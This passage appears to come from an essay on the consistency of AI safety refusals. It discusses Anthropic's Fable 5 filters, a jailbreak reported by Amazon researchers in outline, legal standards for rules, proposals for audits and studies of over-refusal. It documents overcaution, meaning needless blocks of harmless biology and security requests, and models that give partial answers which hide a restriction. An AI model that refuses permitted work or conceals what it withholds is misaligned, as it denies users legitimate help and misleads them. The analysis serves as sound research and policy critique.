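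The company also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would give governments a public reason to act in one case and not in another, though companies would be helping to write the standard officials use to judge them.

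### How the filters became narrower

By August, the biology blocks had become a running joke, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Users had also reported that harmless requests set off safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's rules, with advice from internal and external experts, to set out detailed exemptions for harmless uses. Fable 5 could now more often help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could give health professionals more support with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

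Anthropic has described the resulting 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said that biology fallbacks had fallen by that amount across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, applied the figure to how often harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine triggered the safeguards. The two reductions could be nearly the same if elementary questions caused most of the fallbacks. For example, if they caused 95 of every 100, cutting them by 85% would cut the total by about 81%, though a virologist asking advanced questions might see no improvement.

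The September release loosened the cybersecurity safeguards too. Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than before. Part of the reduction, as at Meta, came from forbidding less, since Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code to exploit them. Anthropic also described the change as 60% fewer false positives, but its own narrow definition of a false positive excluded requests that the old rule deliberately covered.

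Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what the Amazon researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to do. The government withdrew the model in June after learning of their report, Anthropic blocked their technique in July, and in September Anthropic let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities. It had already let people scan source code for them with the less capable Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A programmer who followed the news might understandably think that the rule had depended more on politics than on danger, though there may have been good reasons for each step, and exploits remained off limits throughout.

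Scientists waited longer for wider access. At launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get it within weeks. In September it reported that it had worked with the US government to enrol the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program. Most biologists couldn't enrol yet, and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations.

These changes are consistent with the defence of overbroad rules as a temporary burden. The company had promised at launch to narrow the filters, though public mockery may have sped this up. The defence is weaker for professional biologists, who gained very little from the August update.

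### What usage data could reveal

Changes in the number of people using Fable 5 are hard to interpret as evidence of an effect on trust because of the timing. The hidden safeguard caused an uproar on the first day, so there was no normal period to compare with, and three days after the launch the model became unavailable for nearly three weeks. When it returned, many subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and then had to pay with credits, so a drop in use in mid-July could reflect the price rather than a loss of trust.

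People may also avoid a model for reasons unrelated to refusals. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep the foundation's private questions for 30 days. Anthropic required this retention to catch attackers. This safety measure drove away a user over confidentiality, not arbitrariness.

The August update offers a better comparison because it reached Anthropic's own apps before other companies' cloud services. During the gap, app users who asked elementary biology questions had the narrower filter, while cloud users who asked them still had the old one. Anthropic could check whether attempts to get round the cybersecurity safeguards, which the update didn't change, fell more in the first group. Business customers on the cloud services differ from app users, so Anthropic would need to compare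 how much each group's behaviour changed, not just how often each group made such attempts. If fewer needless biology blocks led to fewer attempts, that would be direct evidence of spillover between AI safety rules.

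## What standard of consistency safeguards should meet

Lawyers have long had standards for judging complaints like those Anthropic and its users made in June 2026, and companies could adapt most of these standards to AI safeguards.

### What rules need in order to work

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of Rex, an imaginary king who tries to make laws and fails in eight ways, each of which points to a requirement. Laws should be general, public, clear, free of contradictions and reasonably stable. They should apply only to future conduct and demand only what people can do. Officials should enforce them as written, which Fuller called congruence.

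Five of these requirements fit AI restrictions well:

- Publicity means that users can find out what the company restricts. Fable 5's hidden safeguard barely met this requirement, because Anthropic disclosed it only in the system card.
- Clarity means that readers can tell which requests a rule covers. OpenAI wants its rules to be precise enough that one person can write a reply to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether the rules allow it.
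- Non-contradiction means that no rule demands what another forbids. A chatbot can't warn people about dangerous mixtures of cleaning products if it may never mention toxic gases.
- Stability means that rules last long enough for people to plan around them. A biologist choosing a model for a six-month project needs to know whether it will still help her in the third month.
- Congruence means that the classifier blocks what the published policy prohibits and lets the rest through.

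The other three cause less trouble. Usage policies already apply to people in general, users can always obey by not asking, and a filter acts on the current request rather than penalizing past ones. A company could still make a retroactive rule by banning someone over requests it allowed at the time.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Fuller's requirements only make rules effective, and that a poisoner could have principles of that kind too. Likewise, an AI company could publish a clear, stable ban on all medical questions and enforce it perfectly, and the ban would still be bad.

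*Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws on Fuller's ideas to judge AI constitutions, the written principles that some developers use in training. Its criteria, which include generality, clarity and coherence, apply to the text, but users mostly deal with how the principles are enforced.

Unlike Fuller's list, administrative law often requires public agencies to give reasons. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if they find it "arbitrary" or "capricious". In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the government's attempt to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the agency hadn't adequately explained its decision. The agency could change its policy, but it had to say why. Courts also expect agencies to treat like cases alike or explain the difference. AI companies could often do this too.

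### How sensible decisions form a senseless pattern

A company can write each rule carefully and still end up with a strange set. Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Ilana Ritov explained how this happens in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002). They asked people to set punitive damages, the money a court makes a wrongdoer pay as punishment. In one case, a child was burned because a firm's pyjamas weren't fire-resistant enough. In another, a bank's dishonest dealings cost a second bank a lot of money. People punished the dishonest bank more when they considered one case at a time, but punished the pyjama firm more when they compared the two.

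People judge a case against others of the same kind, so a big fraud looks serious among financial cases, while a moderate burn looks mild among injuries. American fines had a similar problem. A serious breach of worker safety rules could once cost a firm up to $7,000, while breaking a law that protected wild birds could cost $25,000. Each figure may have seemed reasonable to legislators thinking only about worker safety or only about bird protection.

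AI companies are likely to make the same mistake, because they often have separate rules and classifiers for each subject. Staff who work on chemistry may allow a question about a toxic gas because the gas is mild compared with a nerve agent, while those who work on sexual content may forbid a love scene because it is explicit compared with most romance. Both decisions are defensible, but a novelist who gets both replies will wonder what harm the rules are meant to prevent.

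A company can meet Leventhal's consistency criterion by treating every user the same way, even if its safeguards are inconsistent across subjects. To find that inconsistency, reviewers would have to compare requests from different subjects. They would also need a common scale of harm, and there is no agreed way to weigh a thousand scam victims against a tiny increase in the chance of an epidemic.

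### The same decision for reworded requests

An auditor could write 500 questions in five wordings each and have experts confirm that all five carry the same risk. The auditor would then send each wording to the model several times, since models' decisions vary between runs, and count the questions that got both answers and refusals. If 5% of all such questions got mixed decisions, a sample of 500 would usually give an estimate within two percentage points or so of that rate.

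The auditor should also include pairs that look alike but differ in risk, such as a question about weakening a vaccine virus and one about restoring its strength. Otherwise a company could pass by ignoring the details of requests. Passing wouldn't prove that the decisions were right. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that research on repeated prompting finds only a weak link between consistency and correctness.

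This standard would stop attackers from succeeding just by retrying, but it would also make mistakes repeat. A wording that got past the safeguards once would work for everyone until the company noticed. Developers may also object that a model generates each reply from scratch. They could store decisions on common questions, but not on every question people might ask.

### Stricter treatment of graver harms

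To test whether a system is stricter about more serious harms, an auditor could ask experts to rank requests by how much harm an answer might do, without telling them how the system had handled each one. The auditor would then look for cases where the system refused one request but answered a more dangerous one.

Suppose a chatbot receives five requests about cleaning products. The second and third ask for the same information, so they carry the same risk.

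| Request | Risk | Original decision | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why does the label on bleach say not to mix it? | Lowest | Answer | Answer |
| 2. Which cleaning products should I never mix? | Low | Answer | Answer |
| 3. Which cleaning products make a toxic gas when mixed? | Low | Refusal | Answer |
| 4. How much of each would make the air in a small bathroom unsafe? | Higher | Answer | Safety advice, with a statement that the chatbot is withholding amounts |
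| 5. How can I gas my flatmate without him noticing? | Highest | Refusal | Refusal |

The original decisions fail two standards. The chatbot refuses request 3 but answers request 2, which asks for the same thing in different words. It also answers request 4, which would help a poisoner more than request 3 would. Refusing request 3 and answering request 4 could each seem sensible in isolation, because request 3 mentions making a toxic gas and request 4 could come from a worried cleaner.

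The repaired version answers the first three requests. It gives the worried cleaner the advice she needs, which is to open a window, leave the room and get medical help if she feels ill, and it doesn't give a poisoner the amounts.

The company could also have passed both tests by refusing requests 2, 3 and 4. But then the chatbot would withhold a warning that prevents accidents, so these tests also need a measure of how many harmless requests the system refuses.

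Removing inversions, where a safeguard refuses one request but answers a more dangerous one, weakens security only if the company does it by answering something dangerous. Publishing the full ranking of requests would be riskier, because it would show attackers which answers the experts considered most useful for an attack. An outside auditor could check the safeguards against the ranking and keep it private.

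Some people will object to ranking rules by physical danger. Someone who wants chatbots to refuse erotica may care more about decency than injury, and a scale of physical harm doesn't measure decency. Companies also restrict some things to protect themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since replaced, listed protection from legal and reputational harm as part of one of its goals. A rule made for that reason will seem misplaced in a ranking by danger. If the company gives the real reason, users won't mistake the rule for a judgment about danger.

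### Reasons, notices and disclosure

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) offers a way to score the reasons in refusals. A stock reply that the model is sorry but can't assist scores low because it doesn't acknowledge the request, explain the refusal or suggest anything safer. A top-scoring refusal names the topic. But a fluent refusal can still give a false reason, so an auditor should also compare the message with the company's record of which rule blocked the request. This check works for classifiers, but there may be no such record when the model itself refuses.

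Naming a category, such as toxic gases, gives an attacker little information he couldn't guess, but security staff would reasonably object to naming the exact phrase that triggered the block.

To test whether a company gives notice of changes, an auditor could send the same few hundred requests every week and check whether each large shift in refusals appears in a public log. OpenAI argues that published rules help because they force a company to make changes openly. Its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec shows why the details matter. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of the announcement, mentions that OpenAI expanded its guidance on controlling the side effects of a model's actions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and quotes a log entry showing that OpenAI had also moved this principle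 to a level that users can override.

A log of changes to the written rules won't show changes to a classifier, so those need notices too. A company shouldn't announce a jailbreak fix in advance, because attackers would rush to use the jailbreak, but it could announce the fix a few days afterwards. Engineers who adjust their systems constantly might object to logging trivial changes, so the company could report only those that change the refusal rate for a subject by more than, say, two percentage points.

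Disclosure of fallbacks is easier to check, because the number of fallbacks in the company's records should match the number of notices users received. The notice should appear in the reply, where people will see it. The security drawback, which Anthropic cited for Fable 5, is that a visible safeguard may have to be broader than a hidden one.

### Appeals and verified access

To test appeals, auditors could have people contest 200 blocks that experts consider mistaken, and record how many get an answer and how long it takes. To test a verified access scheme, they would need to send both qualified scientists and impostors through it, because a scheme that admits every scientist is useless if it also admits every impostor.

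Appeals against single refusals might take less staff time than companies fear. If a classifier blocks 10,000 of every million biology requests, users appeal one in twenty of those refusals, and each appeal takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 42 hours of staff time per million requests. However, many people would need an answer to their original question before anyone had read their appeal.

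Verified access makes approved accounts a target for thieves, because whoever takes one over gets whatever its owner could get. It also favours people with recognised employers. Students, hobbyists and scientists at small institutions may find it hard to prove that their work is legitimate, and others won't want to give an AI company their identity documents.

### Error rates and blocking more

Published false-positive rates would show whether a company had made its safeguards more consistent by refusing more requests. The rates should cover all harmless requests, including those on restricted subjects. Independent reviewers could label a sample of blocked requests, but they would have to read users' conversations, which raises a privacy problem.

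The company should also publish how often its system gives harmful answers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 models that anyone can download. The table gives results for five of them on a test built around harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
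| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of giving harmful answers was −0.03, so a model's rate of refusing harmless requests was almost no help in predicting how safe it was. Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and gave harmful answers to about one in nine harmful requests, while Qwen did well on both measures.

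With only 21 models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The study also compares models that were trained differently, whereas lowering a single classifier's threshold usually makes it catch more harmful requests and block more harmless ones. The study shows that a strict model isn't necessarily a safe one, but not that a company can loosen a particular filter without missing more harmful requests.

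Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The earlier Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that the reply might seem discriminatory.

Comparisons of refusal rates between groups need to account for differences in the test prompts. If half of the prompts about one group are hateful and a tenth of those about another are, a model that refuses hateful prompts will refuse a larger share of the prompts about the first group even if it treats both groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted for this by calculating what the refusal rates would be if every group had the same mix of prompts.

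Detailed figures on harmful answers could help attackers find the subject where a system's safeguards are weakest, so a company might publish those figures only for broad categories. Companies may also fear that the one that reports most honestly will look the worst, which is a good reason for all of them to use the same definitions.

### Testing models against their own stated rules

Congruence is hard to test when nobody can say exactly what the rule is. To get around this, Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models whether they refused each of 45 kinds of harmful request by default, what exceptions they made, and whether the wording mattered. An AI judge then sorted the replies into types, such as a promise always to refuse or a rule with exceptions.

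Mittal then sent the models actual requests in fresh conversations and calculated how often each model behaved as its stated rule predicted. A score of 1 means it always did. The last column of the table covers rewordings of the harmful requests, including misspellings, dialect and translations.

| Model | Categories it said it would always refuse | Score | Harmful requests refused | Rewordings refused |
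|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 45 | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

The two models that stated the most sweeping rules followed them least often. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, but its replies for 13 categories were too vague to test, and it refused to describe its policy on hate speech. The four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories. A user who asks several chatbots what they refuse will therefore get different answers, some of which won't match what the chatbots actually do.

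A model can get a low consistency score without doing anything dangerous. DeepSeek said it always refused requests for religious proselytising, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The post was harmless and the stated rule was silly, so the best fix would be to change the rule.

The sharp fall on rewordings may be partly a measurement error. Mittal's program looked for set refusal phrases and counted most long replies without them as answers. If the phrases were all in English, it would have missed long refusals in other languages. The questions also pressed for definite rules, which may have produced stronger commitments than the models would otherwise have given. The four models tested are now old, and one of them, DeepSeek, was also the AI judge, though a second judge agreed with 87% of its classifications.

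A model's description of itself isn't the company's policy. OpenAI's published tests, Model Spec Evals, compare its models with the written Spec. OpenAI reports that newer models follow the Spec more closely, and that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, so they could easily miss a model that breaks a rule one time in fifty.

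### Detailed rules or judgment

Schauer's choice between crude rules and judgment also applies here. A rule against ever stating how much of a gas is dangerous would stop both the poisoner and a safety officer writing a warning notice. A model that used its judgment could help the safety officer, but then the poisoner, and every honest person who had explained their request badly, would see someone else get the answer they were refused.

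OpenAI has argued for both specific guidance and general principles. In its 2025 Spec, it said that working out every answer from general principles was impractical for a model and made its behaviour less predictable. In March 2026 it added that specific guidance reduces variation between similar prompts, though it thought models were becoming better at finding the right behaviour without it. In the October revision, OpenAI arranged the Spec around five values, explaining that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

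The change was smaller than it sounds because most of what OpenAI retired was guidance on style. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm limits and adjustable defaults both remain. Mowshowitz found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and thought the new Spec was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

The new Spec adds guidance on how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants, which could make replies look more uneven. A nurse who has discussed her ward with the chatbot for months might get a fuller answer about overdoses than her brother, who asks the same question from a new account and won't know why the answers differ.

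More detailed rules wouldn't remove all inconsistency. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that people struggle to interpret written rules consistently even in routine work, and that AI agents may struggle more.

Courts deal with this partly through precedent, and OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution that needs case law. Published examples could serve as precedents if they covered difficult cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. For the cleaning products, an example about the bathroom air would be useful because it would show where the company draws the line. An example about gassing a flatmate would teach a model almost nothing.

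Detailed rules make most sense for the worst harms, where a company can accept many false positives. Judgment suits milder harms, provided the company checks the pattern of decisions afterwards rather than relying on each one seeming reasonable.

### Partial answers that hide a restriction

People prefer partial answers to open refusals, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to train its models to answer vaguely without mentioning what they leave out. The company's restrictions would also look less arbitrary, because users would see fewer of them.

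But it would achieve this by keeping users ignorant of the restriction. A safety officer who gets a vague paragraph about ventilation may think nobody knows the dangerous concentration, or that the model isn't very good. If she knew the model had withheld the figure, she could look it up in a reference book. Such an answer conceals a restriction as Fable 5's hidden safeguard did, on a smaller scale.

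Partial answers can be honest. The 2025 Spec told models to explain briefly why they couldn't answer in full and then give as much safe help as possible. In one example, a user asks for a graphic sex scene, and the model replies that it can't write explicit content and offers a version that fades to black.

Telling people that a chatbot's answer is partial might make them like it less. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same partial answers, with a sentence added for one group saying that the chatbot had left something out for safety, and asking both how satisfied they were. They should then show everyone the full answers and ask again. People who hadn't been told about the omission might be more satisfied at first and angrier at the end.

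Auditors would find this standard harder to check than the disclosure of fallbacks, since every answer leaves something out. A chemistry teacher who simplifies a reaction for a child isn't hiding anything. Auditors could compare a model's replies on restricted subjects with its replies on equally technical but unrestricted subjects. If the restricted replies were much vaguer and never mentioned a limit, the company would need to explain the difference.

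### Who writes the rules

A company could meet all of these standards with rules it chose by itself. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) objects that the public doesn't recognise companies as having the authority to write rules that affect everyone. It proposes that public bodies, or professional and industry bodies with public duties, adopt the rules openly, publish their reasons and revise the rules through public procedures. Auditors could then check the models against those rules.

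Setting the rules through public procedures would answer the complaint that Anthropic has no business deciding what biologists may ask, which more consistent enforcement can't do. But public procedures are slow, and a company may need to block a new jailbreak the same afternoon. Legislators also work on one subject at a time, as the fines for harming birds and endangering workers show, so public rules could be just as incoherent as private ones.

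A public body could decide which harms justify a restriction and how many false positives are tolerable, while the company adjusts its classifiers within those limits and reports the results. For now, companies mostly set their own standards. Kembery and colleagues note that these companies have little independent guidance, even on how to write a model spec.
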